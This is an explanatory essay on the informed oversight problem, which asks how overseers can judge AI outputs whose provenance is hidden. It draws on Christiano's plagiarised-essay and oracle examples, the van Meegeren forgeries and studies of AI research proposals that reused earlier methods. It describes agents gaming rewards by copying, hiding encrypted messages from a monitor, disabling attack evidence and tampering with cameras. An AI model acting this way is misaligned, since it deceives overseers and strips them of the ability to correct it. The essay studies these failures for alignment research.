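# Judging AI outputs when their origin is hidden

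## Why the finished work may not be enough to judge it

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their outputs, such as answers, pictures or computer programs, and adjusting the systems so that later outputs score higher. The system being trained is the *agent*, the person or AI system that judges its outputs is the *overseer*, and the score is the *reward*. This training depends on the overseer being able to tell good work from bad. In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), gave an example where the overseer may not be able to. An overseer wants original art, and the agent produces a painting. The overseer may be unable to evaluate the painting without knowing which other artworks it drew on.

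The overseer can be much cleverer than the agent and still be unable to tell whether a picture is derivative. The agent needs to look at only one existing picture to make a derivative one, but the overseer may have to look through all of them to establish that it is derivative. At one second per comparison, a collection of a million pictures takes more than eleven days. The computation that produced the picture contains the answer. If the agent looked up a particular artwork while it worked, a record of the look-up would settle the question. But the agent may have memorised the artwork during earlier training, so that traces of it are somewhere in the numerical weights that determine its behaviour. Christiano thought overseers would need new techniques for that case.

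The *provenance* of an AI output is the sources, reasoning, actions and training that produced it. Christiano called the difficulty of judging work from the output alone the informed oversight problem. *Informed oversight* means judging an agent's output while knowing everything the agent knows about the output's quality.

Experts have made expensive mistakes of this sort about human painters. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, an 83-year-old art historian and leading authority on Johannes Vermeer, examined a newly discovered painting, *The Supper at Emmaus*. The website Essential Vermeer reproduces his verdict that it was "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer". A Rotterdam museum beat the Rijksmuseum to the picture for 520,000 guilders, according to CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting*, which carries the museum's press release. The painter was Han van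 Meegeren, a Dutch artist of modest reputation. He had taken a real seventeenth-century painting, rubbed away most of the image with pumice and water while keeping the network of cracks, mixed his pigments with the synthetic resin Bakelite, and baked the canvas to harden the paint. He chose a religious scene because experts could have compared a domestic interior, the kind of picture for which Vermeer is famous, with those in museums. The scene also suited Bredius's theory that Italian painting had influenced Vermeer. The forgery came to light only because van Meegeren confessed after the Second World War, as Museum Boijmans Van Beuningen's *The Supper at Emmaus* recounts. He was facing a charge of collaboration, punishable by death, for selling another "Vermeer" to Hermann Göring, and his defence was that he had painted it himself.

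### Qualities that the output settles, and qualities that it does not

Some qualities depend only on the output. The statement that 17 × 23 = 391 is right whether the agent multiplied, looked it up in a table or guessed. A program that passes a fixed test does so regardless of who wrote it.

A quality can be judged from the finished work alone only if two identical outputs must either both have it or both lack it. Correctness meets this condition, because an exact copy of a correct sum is also correct. Originality does not, since one of two identical pictures may have been copied from the other. Honesty about the steps taken also fails the condition, because the sentence "I checked the total twice" may be true from one agent and false from another. The same is true of the absence of a hidden purpose. Two agents may recommend the same supplier in the same words, one because the supplier is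 cheapest and the other because the choice serves an aim that the overseer would reject.

A single output often has some qualities that can be judged from the finished work and others that can't. An agent may add up a column of figures correctly and then falsely claim that it checked the total twice. An overseer who redoes the sum confirms the total but learns almost nothing about whether the agent checked it.

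Real paintings are never identical in every detail, and van Meegeren's canvases did carry some evidence against him. CODART reports that later analysis of *The Supper at Emmaus* found pigments that did not exist before the nineteenth century. Willy Auping, a curator at the Kröller-Müller Museum, wrote in a diary that it was absurd to take another of the fakes, *The Washing of the Feet*, for a Vermeer; the Rijksmuseum had paid 1.3 million guilders for it. The case is therefore weaker than the thought experiment, because anyone with the right instruments, or less faith in the accepted view, could have found the evidence. Still, news about the paintings' origin changed most minds. The art historian Arie Bob de Vries listed forty-three works in the 1939 edition of his book on Vermeer and thirty-five in the 1948 edition. He said he had removed every doubtful picture because of the forgery affair,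 although the canvases looked the same as they had in 1939.

The origin of a digital output may be harder to determine than that of a canvas, which has pigment to analyse. A copied paragraph and an independently written one can consist of exactly the same characters.

### How training uses judgements and examples

*Human feedback training*, often called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), usually starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The model writes two or more answers to the same request. A person reads them and marks the better one, or rates each. Once the developers have many such judgements, they train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It takes in a request and an answer and returns a number *r*. A common formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer *x* to answer *y* at

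$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means a chance of about 88 per cent. The agent then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes the agent's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The formula uses only the answers and the request they respond to. If *x* and *y* are the same picture, then *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*) are the same number, however each picture was made. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the agent directly from the same kind of human comparisons. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) points out that both approaches need people to judge outputs accurately, and that once the outputs exceed what people can evaluate, training risks rewarding answers that only look good, such as misleading or flattering ones.

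*Imitation learning* uses no scores. The developers collect requests $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n$ and the answers $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_n$ that a person gave, then adjust the model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, maximising $\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$. If the answers come from another model, this is called *distillation*. Here too, the training signal contains only finished work. It leaves out whatever the person read, tried and discarded before writing $y_i$, unless the developers recorded and included it.

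In another form of imitation learning, a second system acts as a judge. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a system A that answers questions and a system B that tries to tell A's answers from a human's. Training rewards A for fooling B, so A improves only in ways that B can detect. If B understands grammar but not content, A learns only to write grammatical answers. Similarly, if A makes pictures and B cannot tell an original from a reworked old one, A gets as much reward for reworking. The developers cannot simply show B how A made each picture, because that would reveal which pictures are A's.

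In either method, developers can add information to the output, such as a log of the agent's actions, its written reasoning or its own account of its sources. Without this information, the training signal cannot reflect the output's origin.

### Two identical paintings

Suppose an agent can fill a commission by copying an obscure painting or by composing a new one, and both methods happen to produce the same image, pixel for pixel. The overseer cares a great deal about originality, but the two pictures look identical, so the overseer gives each 8 out of 10.

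The reward now gives the agent no reason to compose, so it will learn whichever method is easier. Copying takes less skill, so the agent is likely to find it sooner in training, and it takes less computation, which matters wherever the developers limit or penalise computation. It is also more dependable. Suppose copies of admired pictures score 8 every time, while attempts at something new score 8 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 6. Training strengthens whatever earns more than the agent's usual reward, so it steadily pushes the agent towards copying. If the overseer knew where each picture came from and gave copies nothing, new work would still average 6 while copies would score 0.

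Even a suspicious overseer cannot reward originality without knowing which pictures are copies. Suppose the overseer values an original at 10 and a copy at 0, and believes, correctly, that half of all pictures like this one are copies. Its best estimate for any single picture is then 5, so an original and a copy both receive 5, and the incentive to compose is still zero. The overseer is attentive and perfectly calibrated (its probabilities match the true frequencies), but it doesn't know whether this particular picture was copied, and that information is in the agent's own process.

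### Feedback that is merely expensive

Slow or expensive judging is a different problem. If an agent compiles a company's accounts, with 100,000 entries, and the overseer has every receipt, then all the relevant information is available. An accountant could check each entry against its receipt, but it would take weeks. The company can check a sample, hire more accountants, or train a model to predict what the accountants would find.

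Taylor and colleagues distinguish informed oversight from *scalable oversight*, a problem that Dario Amodei and colleagues also discussed in 2016. Scalable oversight concerns human feedback that is expensive. Informed oversight concerns agents that are complex and potentially deceptive, and the feedback need not be expensive. Their example is a system that writes novels. It may be less intelligent than its overseer by many measures and still plagiarise a book, using a simple rewriting scheme that defeats a text search. Anyone who compared the two novels side by side would easily see the copying, but the overseer doesn't know the title of the other book, and rereading the submitted novel will not reveal it. Taylor and colleagues credit Christiano with the general observation that being cleverer than the agent is not sufficient, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

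The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, because an overseer with unlimited resources and a complete library could detect plagiarism by comparing the submission with every novel in existence. Taylor and colleagues give a second example, which they admit is less plausible, where such a search would not work. System A draws pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A is not smuggling messages to a third system, C. A could hide a message in the lowest-order bits of the image, which encode colour variations too small to see and would be random in an innocent picture. If A encrypts the message with C's public key, the hidden bits look random to anyone without C's private key. B does not have that key, so it has no effective way to tell the innocent pictures from the others, even if it is more intelligent than A. Having more inspectors look at the same pictures would not help.

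Informed oversight is also limited because it only requires the overseer to know what the agent knows. If an agent designs a new glue that is toxic, but nothing in the agent or its training indicates this, an overseer who knew everything the agent knew would still approve the glue. That failure is serious, but it is different from the one informed oversight is meant to prevent.

Later writers use "scalable oversight" more broadly. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, which can include both the accounts and the painting. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* stays closer to the narrow sense and considers how much a developer can afford to spend on judging each action. If large models learn from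 fewer examples, developers might do best to buy far fewer judgements and pay much more for each. A bigger budget directly remedies the problem with the accounts, but it helps with the painting only to the extent that it buys evidence about origin. Historians of Vermeer now spend some of their money on such evidence. According to Essential Vermeer, laboratory analysis has become an integral part of studying the painter since the van Meegeren affair, and an expert's intuition is no longer considered a reliable basis for judging his work.

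## A plagiarised essay: the 2016 statement of the problem

In 2016, Christiano described the problem as a game between an agent, A, and an overseer, B. A receives an input *x*, such as a request, and produces an output *y* = A(*x*). B looks at *x* and *y* and gives A a reward, B(*x*, *y*). The user instead cares about U(*x*, *y*), a number that is high when the output really is good. Training searches for a version of A that earns high rewards. It never uses U, because nobody can look U up and only B's rewards are available.

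Christiano asked how to change the game so that the trained A would maximise U "to the best of A's ability". The aim is to rule out an A that could have produced something better for the user but received more reward for producing something worse. Nobody expects A to write better than it can, or to avoid harms it cannot foresee, such as the toxicity of the glue.

This mattered to Christiano in practice because he had been arguing for *approval-directed agents*, AI systems that take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly. Taylor and colleagues point out that this design assumes that a cleverer overseer, given time to think, can adequately judge a simpler agent.

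### Why a better-informed overseer ought to be enough

There is a good argument for that assumption, which Christiano gave in an essay called *Adequate oversight*. Suppose B always pays its honest best guess at U. Write $E_A$ for an average over everything A considers possible, weighted by how likely A thinks each possibility is, and $E_B$ for the same average from B's side. B's payment is then $E_B[U(x,y)]$. If B has all of A's information, and perhaps more, then

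$$E_A[B(x,y)] = E_A\big[E_B[U(x,y)]\big] = E_A[U(x,y)]$$

The second step uses the law of iterated expectations, by which your best forecast of a better-informed person's estimate is your own estimate. A patient who has told a doctor everything, and who expects the doctor to put the risk of an operation at 10 per cent, should already put it at 10 per cent. The left-hand side of the equation is the reward A expects, and the right-hand side is how good A expects the output to be. Since the two sides are equal for every *y*, an A that chooses the output with the highest expected reward also chooses the one it expects to be best for the user.

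B doesn't have to be right about every output for this to work. *Informed oversight* (Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat, 2016) requires B's payment to be an *efficient* estimate of U relative to A, which means that A cannot predict B's mistakes. B may overpay for some essays and underpay for others by large amounts, as long as A can't tell which. If A can tell, it can earn more by submitting the essays for which B will overpay.

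The argument fails because being cleverer than A, or even knowing far more, does not guarantee that B is efficient. While producing *y*, A may learn a fact that B never considers. Suppose an excellent original essay is worth 1 to the user, a decent one 0.5 and a plagiarised one −1. A has two drafts. One is plain, and B can see that it is original, so B would give it a reward of 0.5. The other is polished. B correctly estimates that one polished essay in ten is a copy, so B would give it 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. But A copied this essay from a book, so A knows it is worth −1. A still gets a higher reward by submitting it, even though B's estimate is good for polished essays in general and A knows only one relevant fact that B does not.

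Training can also give a weaker agent knowledge that its overseer lacks. It adjusts the agent's weights over a very large number of examples, and the weights may pick up regularities that help the agent predict which actions will work. An overseer could study the same examples and miss those regularities. Christiano thought it far from obvious that any explicit procedure for the overseer would capture everything the agent had learned.

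### The copied analysis

Christiano's main example is an essay. As William Saunders describes it in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, A has to write an original critical analysis of some topic, using a library for research. The user does not want A to plagiarise any of the books, but the library is so large that B can look at only a small fraction of it when setting the reward.

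Suppose the library holds a million books and B can open a hundred of them for each essay. An honest A reads some books on the topic, forms its own view and writes it up. A dishonest A finds a book that already contains a good analysis and rewords it. B may be a superb critic who reads the result carefully, and its opinion of the argument may be entirely correct, because the analysis is good and somebody thought hard about it before publishing it. A more discerning B would rate the stolen essay even higher. To detect the plagiarism, B only needs the title of the book that A copied.

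If B opens a hundred books at random, it has one chance in 10,000 of finding the source. If only 2,000 of the books deal with the topic and B picks its hundred from those, its chance rises to one in twenty. But A can respond by taking its analysis from a book that B is unlikely to open, for instance by adapting an essay about a different play.

Christiano's game treats plagiarism a little differently from the two identical paintings. U depends only on *x* and *y*, so two identical essays on the same topic must have the same value, however A came to write them. Plagiarism therefore has to be a relation between the text and the library, and an essay is bad if it closely follows some book there. An honest writer who happened to reproduce a library book word for word would count as a plagiarist, but with a long essay that hardly ever happens. The simplification therefore does little harm, and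 it ensures that the question of whether an essay is plagiarised has an answer. That answer is in the library, but B doesn't have the resources to find it. The simplification would be a bigger problem for a quality such as the absence of a hidden purpose, since there may be no book or other object that B could ever compare with the output.

### How far apart cheating and detection can be

With a library, a big enough budget would close the gap. Christiano also gave a toy model, based on counting queries, in which the gap is much wider. It uses an *oracle*, a black box with a fixed table of answers. A and B can learn what is in the table only by sending queries, one at a time. In a version with definite numbers, *x* is a string of 20 bits (zeros and ones), and the oracle accepts two kinds of query:

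- **Test.** Send any 200-bit string *y*, and the oracle returns 20 bits. They look random, but they are always the same for the same *y*. If they match *x*, then *y* passes.
- **Shortcut.** Send *x* together with any 160-bit string *z*, and the oracle returns a 200-bit string that passes. Nothing about the string shows that it came from a shortcut.

The user wants a string that passes and that no shortcut produces. So U(*x*, *y*) is 1 if *y* passes and no *z* leads to it, −1 if *y* passes but some *z* leads to it, and 0 if *y* fails.

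An honest A tries strings at random. Each has one chance in 2²⁰ of passing, so the search takes about 2²⁰ queries, or a little over a million. (Roughly 2¹⁸⁰ strings pass and at most 2¹⁶⁰ come from shortcuts, so an honest search will hit a shortcut string by accident only about once in a million times.) A dishonest A picks any *z* and gets its answer with one shortcut query.

B can confirm with a single query that *y* passes, but both kinds of string pass. To expose the cheat, B has to find the *z* that A used, and the only way is to try candidates until one produces *y*. There are 2¹⁶⁰ candidates, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. At a billion queries a second, trying them all would take about 5 × 10³¹ years. Suppose B can make a million times as many queries as an honest A needs. Its chance of finding *z* is then about one in 2¹²⁰, which is effectively zero. Although B is much more powerful than A by any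 ordinary measure, it has almost no chance of learning what A learned from a single query.

Honest agents that can make few queries are also at a disadvantage. One limited to a thousand queries per attempt will find a passing string about once in a thousand attempts, while an agent that cheats succeeds every time. Early in training, almost all the successes that B rewards would come from shortcuts.

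The oracle is contrived. Its table has no structure, so intelligence doesn't help B, whereas a real library has a catalogue, and books on the same subject resemble one another. The model still refutes the general claim that a sufficiently superior overseer can always judge a weaker agent's work, but counting oracle queries can't show how large the gap is in a real task.

### Proofs that an output is good, and proofs that it is bad

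jessicat gives several more examples, all of them cases where an answer is easy to produce and hard to check. One uses Sudoku, the puzzle in which each row, column and box of a grid must contain every digit once. A solves the puzzle and hands over only part of its solution. The user wants a partial grid that somebody could complete. B can solve the puzzle as well, but if the puzzle has many solutions, B's will usually disagree with A's, so solving it tells B nothing about whether A's fragment is sound.

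Checking that the fragment breaks no rule is not enough either. For example, a 4 × 4 Sudoku uses the digits 1 to 4 and has 2 × 2 boxes. Suppose the first two cells of the top row hold 1 and 2, and the bottom two cells of the third column hold 3 and 4. No digit repeats in any row, column or box. But the top cell of the third column can't hold 1 or 2, which are already in its row, or 3 or 4, which are already in its column, so nobody can complete the grid. The problem is easy to spot in a puzzle this small, but finding it in a very large one may take a lot of searching.

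Two further examples use a *one-way function*, a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. SHA-256, a standard function in computer security, is believed to be one. It turns any input into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the bits to the input. A 256-bit string is *stamped* here if SHA-256 produces it from an input consisting of 111 followed by some 100-bit string *x*. In the first example, the user wants a stamped string. A picks an *x*, runs the function once and hands over the result. B sees 256 random-looking bits, and would have to try up to 2¹⁰⁰ inputs to find out whether they are stamped.

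If the user instead wants an *unstamped* string, A should toss a coin 256 times, since only about one string in 2¹⁵⁶ is stamped. B still can't tell whether A did this or ran the function. B has the same problem with the cat picture that may carry an encrypted message. It has to give every picture the same score, so it either fails to reward pictures without a message or also rewards those with one.

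In all these examples, B can't judge the output if the output is all it has. The examples differ in how A could help, a distinction Christiano drew in a comment preserved on Arbital's *Informed oversight* page. In some cases, A can give a short proof that a good answer is good. In others, there is no such proof, only a short proof that a bad answer is bad.

| The agent's output | It is good if | Short proof that it is good | Short proof that it is bad |
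|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a large Sudoku | somebody could complete it | the full solution | usually none |
| A string that should be stamped | some *x* leads to it | that *x* | none |
| A string that should be unstamped | no *x* leads to it | none | the *x* that leads to it |
| A cat picture | it hides no message | none | the message and how A encrypted it |
| A critical analysis | it follows no book in the library | none | the book |
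| A string that passes the oracle's test | no *z* leads to it | none | the *z* that leads to it |

B can easily deal with the Sudoku and the stamped string, without any insight into how A operates, by announcing that it will reward only outputs that come with a proof. If A has done the work, it already has the proof and wants to hand it over, and if it hasn't, it has no proof to give.

That rule is useless for the other four. An honest A can't give a short proof that its work is original, because originality depends on every book in the library. Only a dishonest A has decisive evidence, and it would lose its reward by producing it. Christiano wrote that real tasks will have many arguments on both sides, and that the difficulty is getting the agent to reveal the arguments against its own work. One response is to train A to explain itself even when the explanation lowers its score, and another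 is to extract the evidence from A's computation.

jessicat suggests a neater solution for the unstamped string, which is for B to encourage A to choose it in a provably random manner. B could even supply the randomness itself by tossing a coin for each of A's 256 bits and flipping the bit on heads, which makes the result random whatever A started with. The same method would scramble any message in the lowest-order bits of a cat picture, even if B never found out whether there was one. But jessicat doubts that this idea will help with other kinds of problems, and it wouldn't help with the essay. B can overwrite those bits of the picture because the user doesn't care what is in them, but there is no part of an essay that B could randomise to remove the plagiarism and leave the analysis intact.

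Christiano was not fully satisfied with the hidden message as an example. Hiding a message takes more work than filling the same bits at random, so an agent that only maximises reward has no reason to do it. Plagiarism is a better example in that respect, because copying is easier than composing, but the difference in difficulty between cheating and detecting it is much smaller. He wanted a plausible task in which cheating is both easier than honest work and nearly impossible to detect. The oracle task has both properties but is not plausible.

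One reply to Christiano proposed a puzzle in which A receives a network of labelled points and connections, along with a rule for calculating a number from it, and has to produce a genuinely different network that gives the same number. Shuffling the points of the original gives the right number immediately, but the network is still essentially the same. Finding a genuinely different one is probably hard. Recognising a shuffled copy might be hard too, though mathematicians already had a fairly fast method in prospect for ordinary networks, and the proposer was not sure that the example worked.

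### Fitting the penalty to the odds of being caught

Saunders accepts that B will usually miss the plagiarism and tries to make A behave well anyway. His idea comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that a punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". B needs a check with a nonzero probability of catching a forbidden output. When the check catches one, B imposes a penalty inversely proportional to that probability.

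In the million-book library, B opens a hundred random books and so catches a copied essay once in 10,000 times. Let an undetected copy earn 1. With a penalty of 10,000, a copy earns on average 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 10,000 = −0.0001, which is worse than handing in nothing. An A that understands the arrangement will not copy, even though B almost never catches anyone. (Saunders suggests, as one possibility, that B might draw a set of books uniformly from all possible sets. Such a set would contain about half the library on average, so B would have to restrict itself to small ones.)

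The proposal assumes that A models the rewards correctly, but ordinary training may not teach it to. A system trained by trial and error learns from the rewards it receives. If training includes a thousand copied essays, there is a 90 per cent chance that B catches none of them, in which case A will have learned that copying is rewarded. In the oracle task, a B that checks one *z* per output would need a penalty of about 2¹⁶⁰, and B would never impose it in any training run. The scheme therefore works only on agents that can reason about a penalty they have never experienced, though these may be the agents that most need supervision.

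Saunders also points out that the incentives go wrong when A is unsure whether its output is forbidden. Suppose A has not read the whole library, so it can't rule out that its essay resembles some book by accident. The more books that could be used as evidence of plagiarism, the larger the penalty A should expect. This gives A an incentive to write about an obscure blog post rather than Shakespeare, even if the user would value the essay on Shakespeare more. A also has an incentive to work in ways that would leave less evidence if the output turned out to be forbidden. Saunders shows how B could correct for this if it knew the exact chance of detection, but he admits that this chance is hard to calculate and that a cautious estimate would only partly fix the problem.

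### Does all training by reward face this problem?

Christiano argued that anyone who trains AI systems by reward has to solve informed oversight. Whenever A can distinguish two outputs by something the user cares about and B can't, B gives both the same reward, as the overseer did with the two identical paintings. As agents improve, they will notice more of these differences. Unless B learns about them too, A will use its additional knowledge to earn reward, and will help the user only by luck.

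A sceptical reader asked why it matters so much whether an AI system makes original art. Christiano replied with a case from computer security. A user wants an agent to protect a network and rewards it highly whenever there is no sign of an attack. The agent searches for actions that will lead the user to conclude that no attack took place. It could stop attackers or disable whatever would have revealed them, and the network would look the same to the user either way.

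The claim is too broad. For a task such as multiplying 17 by 23, B can make the reward exactly equal to U, and A cannot use anything it knows to cheat. But there are fewer such tasks than there seem to be. A program may pass every test and still contain a flaw that the tests do not cover, and a user who asks for a working program usually cares about such flaws too.

The same reader suggested that B could refuse to reward anything it doesn't understand. Christiano gave two answers. Some actions reliably work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a developer who gives them up will have a weaker system than a rival who doesn't. There is also no clear line between outputs B understands and outputs it doesn't, since every action has some consequences B can foresee and others it can't. The library example supports the second answer, because if B rewarded only essays it had confirmed were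 original, it would never reward any.

The first answer is about competition, so the "has to" in Christiano's claim applies to developers who want to keep up with others, not to those content with a weaker system.

Saunders's scheme also narrows the claim, because B does not need to know what A knows every time. It is enough that bad outputs get a lower average reward than good ones over all the checks B might make. But B still needs some chance of finding the evidence, and A has to respond to a penalty that it may never have received.

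The argument is also about incentives, which do not fully determine what a trained system does. If copying and composing earned the same reward and took the same effort, training would push A towards neither, and A would keep its earlier habits. An agent that began by imitating honest writers might go on composing, but B's rewards would not help preserve that habit.

A developer could instead train A without rewards, only to imitate good examples. Christiano agreed that the overseer would then not need informed oversight to set the right training goal, but he thought the overseer would still need it to catch sophisticated reasoning inside the trained system that served a different goal. He also doubted that imitation alone could match the performance of systems trained by reward.

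Christiano later added a note to his statement of the problem, saying that by the end of 2016 it no longer seemed to him the most serious one. He kept working on closely related questions, and in *Towards formalizing universality* he tried to define what it would mean for a question-answering system to be better informed than any particular simpler computation. B would have to be in that position for the expectation argument to hold. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider an AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that picks whichever actions lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model may then contain the information that the cameras are wrong, while the people judging the plan see only happy humans on the screen.

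## AI research proposals that experts judged to be new

Christiano's plagiarised essay was a thought experiment, but experts have since had to judge the originality of real AI writing without a record of how the AI produced it. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared research proposals by an AI agent with proposals by human researchers. All the proposals were for better ways to prompt language models, a topic in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

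Forty-nine researchers wrote one proposal each. The AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieved up to 120 papers on a topic and generated 4,000 short ideas. It discarded near-duplicates, leaving about 200, and ranked the rest in a tournament by repeatedly picking the better of two. A language model then rewrote every proposal, human or AI, in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than chance.

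Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. On a scale of 1 to 10, they gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The human authors probably did not submit their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot. The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

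AI systems have improved so much since 2024 that these scores no longer measure what AI can do, but they are still evidence of what experts can detect by reading. The reviewers were careful. They spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, and in 80 of the 298 reviews they linked to existing papers to argue that a proposal was not new.

### Thirteen experts who presumed plagiarism

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told thirteen experts to presume that each document was plagiarised and to look for the source. AI wrote all 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them with Si and colleagues' agent, on twelve topics in natural language processing, and took four more from Si and colleagues' published examples. The other ten were sample papers from the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's automated research system.

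For the 36 new proposals, each of twelve experts received five on a topic and assessed the three closest to their own expertise. They often spent more than an hour on a single document. They scored how closely its method matched earlier work:

| Score | Relation to earlier work |
|---|---|
| 5 | The method corresponds one-to-one with methods in one or two earlier papers |
| 4 | Much of the method combines parts of two or three earlier papers |
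| 3 | The method resembles existing work, but does not correspond exactly to any small set of papers |
| 2 | The resemblance is slight, and the method is mostly new |
| 1 | The method is completely new |

Gupta and Pruthi counted a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism, since none of the documents credited its source. They then asked the source papers' authors whether they agreed, and 12 of the 50 documents (24 per cent) kept a score of 4 or 5. Another six had such a score without confirmation from a source author, which brings the total to 36 per cent. Gupta and Pruthi report that a further 32 per cent partly overlapped with earlier work. The experts judged only two documents completely new.

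One of the matched documents, *Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification*, comes from Si and colleagues' study. It proposes a way to estimate how confident a language model should be in its answer. Gupta and Pruthi matched it with *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues.

| Step | The AI proposal | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Produce several solutions to the same problem | Produce several answers to the same question |
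| Compare | Rate how far each pair of solutions support each other | Rate how similar each pair of answers are |
| Connect | Build a "resonance graph", with solutions as points and mutual support as links | Build a weighted adjacency matrix, a table of numbers that describes the same kind of graph |
| Measure | Calculate uncertainty from properties of the graph | Calculate uncertainty from properties of the graph |

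The two methods follow the same sequence of steps but differ in their details. For example, the proposal has the language model itself compare the solutions, while Lin and colleagues relied mainly on a separate model trained to recognise when one sentence implies or contradicts another. The proposal does not mention Lin and colleagues.

In the 2024 study, three reviewers had each given this proposal 6 for novelty, which the review form defined as reasonably novel and probably enough for a new paper. All three noticed that it resembled known methods of checking whether a model's answers agree. But one wrote, "I haven't seen (and couldn't find) any prior work" with exactly the same idea, and singled out the graph as the unfamiliar part. The graph is also the proposal's clearest link to the work of Lin and colleagues. Pruthi's *Detecting AI Slop in Research and Beyond* uses the phrase "resonance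 graph" as an example of how models reinvent terminology.

A rating of 6 is well above the human average of 4.84. If developers had used these ratings as rewards, they would have rewarded the agent more for this proposal than for a typical idea from a researcher.

### Why the automatic checks missed the sources

Systems that generate research ideas usually check novelty automatically, typically by searching a database of papers and asking a language model whether any of the results is too close to the new idea. Gupta and Pruthi found that the copied documents had passed the systems' built-in checks. The agent had also received instructions not to copy the papers it retrieved or build on them.

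A check of this kind has to find the source among millions of papers and recognise that the two methods match. To separate these tasks, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write 480 proposals, each deliberately plagiarised from one known paper. They then tested several detectors. In one test, they gave a language model both the proposal and its source. In others, the model had to find the source, either alone or with Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. They also tried OpenScholar, which answers questions from the scientific literature, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker.

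The language models did far better when they were given the source. None of the detectors that had to find it was accurate enough to rely on, even though copying from a single paper should be easier to detect than copying from several, which earns a 4 on the experts' scale. Finding the source was the main bottleneck, as it was for the overseer with a million books and time to open only a hundred.

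The change of vocabulary helps to explain why the reuse of an existing method is hard to detect. A search for "resonance graph" will not find a paper that calls the same thing a weighted adjacency matrix, and software that looks for shared wording will miss the overlap. An expert may recognise the method, but only if they have read a paper that describes it.

It is much easier to tell that an AI system wrote a proposal than to tell where the system got the idea. Gupta and Pruthi trained a classifier on titles and abstracts, and it distinguished Claude 3.5 Sonnet's proposals from human ones with 98.6 per cent accuracy.

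### How far to trust the 24 per cent

Gupta and Pruthi's paper won an outstanding paper award at ACL, a leading conference in the field, but one of its peer reviewers had recommended revising and resubmitting it. The reviewer mainly objected that nobody had searched for the sources of human-written proposals in the same way. Human researchers also reinvent and recombine earlier methods, often without knowing it, and an expert who spent an hour looking for the source of a human proposal might find one just as often.

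Gupta and Pruthi responded by using a language model to look for signs of plagiarism in the peer reviews of 990 human-written papers from four conferences in 2016 and 2017. The share of papers that would have scored 4 or 5 ranged from 0.8 per cent at one conference to 6.3 per cent at another. This comparison is weak because those reviewers had not been told to presume plagiarism, and neither had the reviewers who gave *Semantic Resonance* a 6. If that presumption makes as much difference as Gupta and Pruthi argue, experts needed to read the human papers with it too. A better test would mix human and AI proposals, hide which is which, and tell the experts to presume that all of them are plagiarised. Gupta and Pruthi add that the problem would be serious even if the rates were equal, because AI makes plagiarism so easy that it could overwhelm peer review.

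The instruction to presume plagiarism may also have led experts to see copying where there was only a general similarity. Gupta and Pruthi compare their approach to looking for bugs in software, where people who assume there are bugs find more of them and anyone can then confirm that the bugs are real. The analogy is imperfect because similarity between methods is a matter of degree, while a bug either makes the program fail or doesn't. The source authors provided some protection, since they didn't approve every accusation and disagreed strongly enough to lower four scores by two points or more. But a researcher who is asked whether an AI system has copied their work may be inclined to say yes.

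The 24 per cent rate is a poor estimate of how often AI systems in general reuse ideas. Even if the 50 documents had been a random sample, that rate would be compatible with a true rate of about 14 to 37 per cent. They weren't random, since experts chose the proposals closest to their own work, where they were most likely to know the sources. Forty of the documents came from a single agent, and all 50 were about one field. Most of the new proposals had only one rater. Gupta, the first author, was one of the thirteen experts and had found substantial overlap in six of ten published examples during the exploratory stage, so up to half of the twelve confirmed cases could come from his early reading. The individual matches are better evidence, because anyone can compare the two papers in each match.

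### Overlap without copying

A match shows that an idea was not new, but not that the model copied it. The model may have been trained on Lin and colleagues' paper, or it may have reached the same method by combining more general ideas. Developers do not publish the training data of models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Gupta and Pruthi could not check.

There is good evidence that models can reach an idea independently. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 3,000 research ideas, a hundred from each of 30 papers published in 2025. Another model compared the ideas with earlier papers and with papers that appeared after March 2026. For 407 ideas, about one in seven, it found at least one of the idea's contributions in the later papers and none in the earlier ones. Sonnet 4.6's training data ended in January 2026, so it could not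 have copied the later papers. The test was looser than Gupta and Pruthi's, since one shared contribution was enough and a model did the matching.

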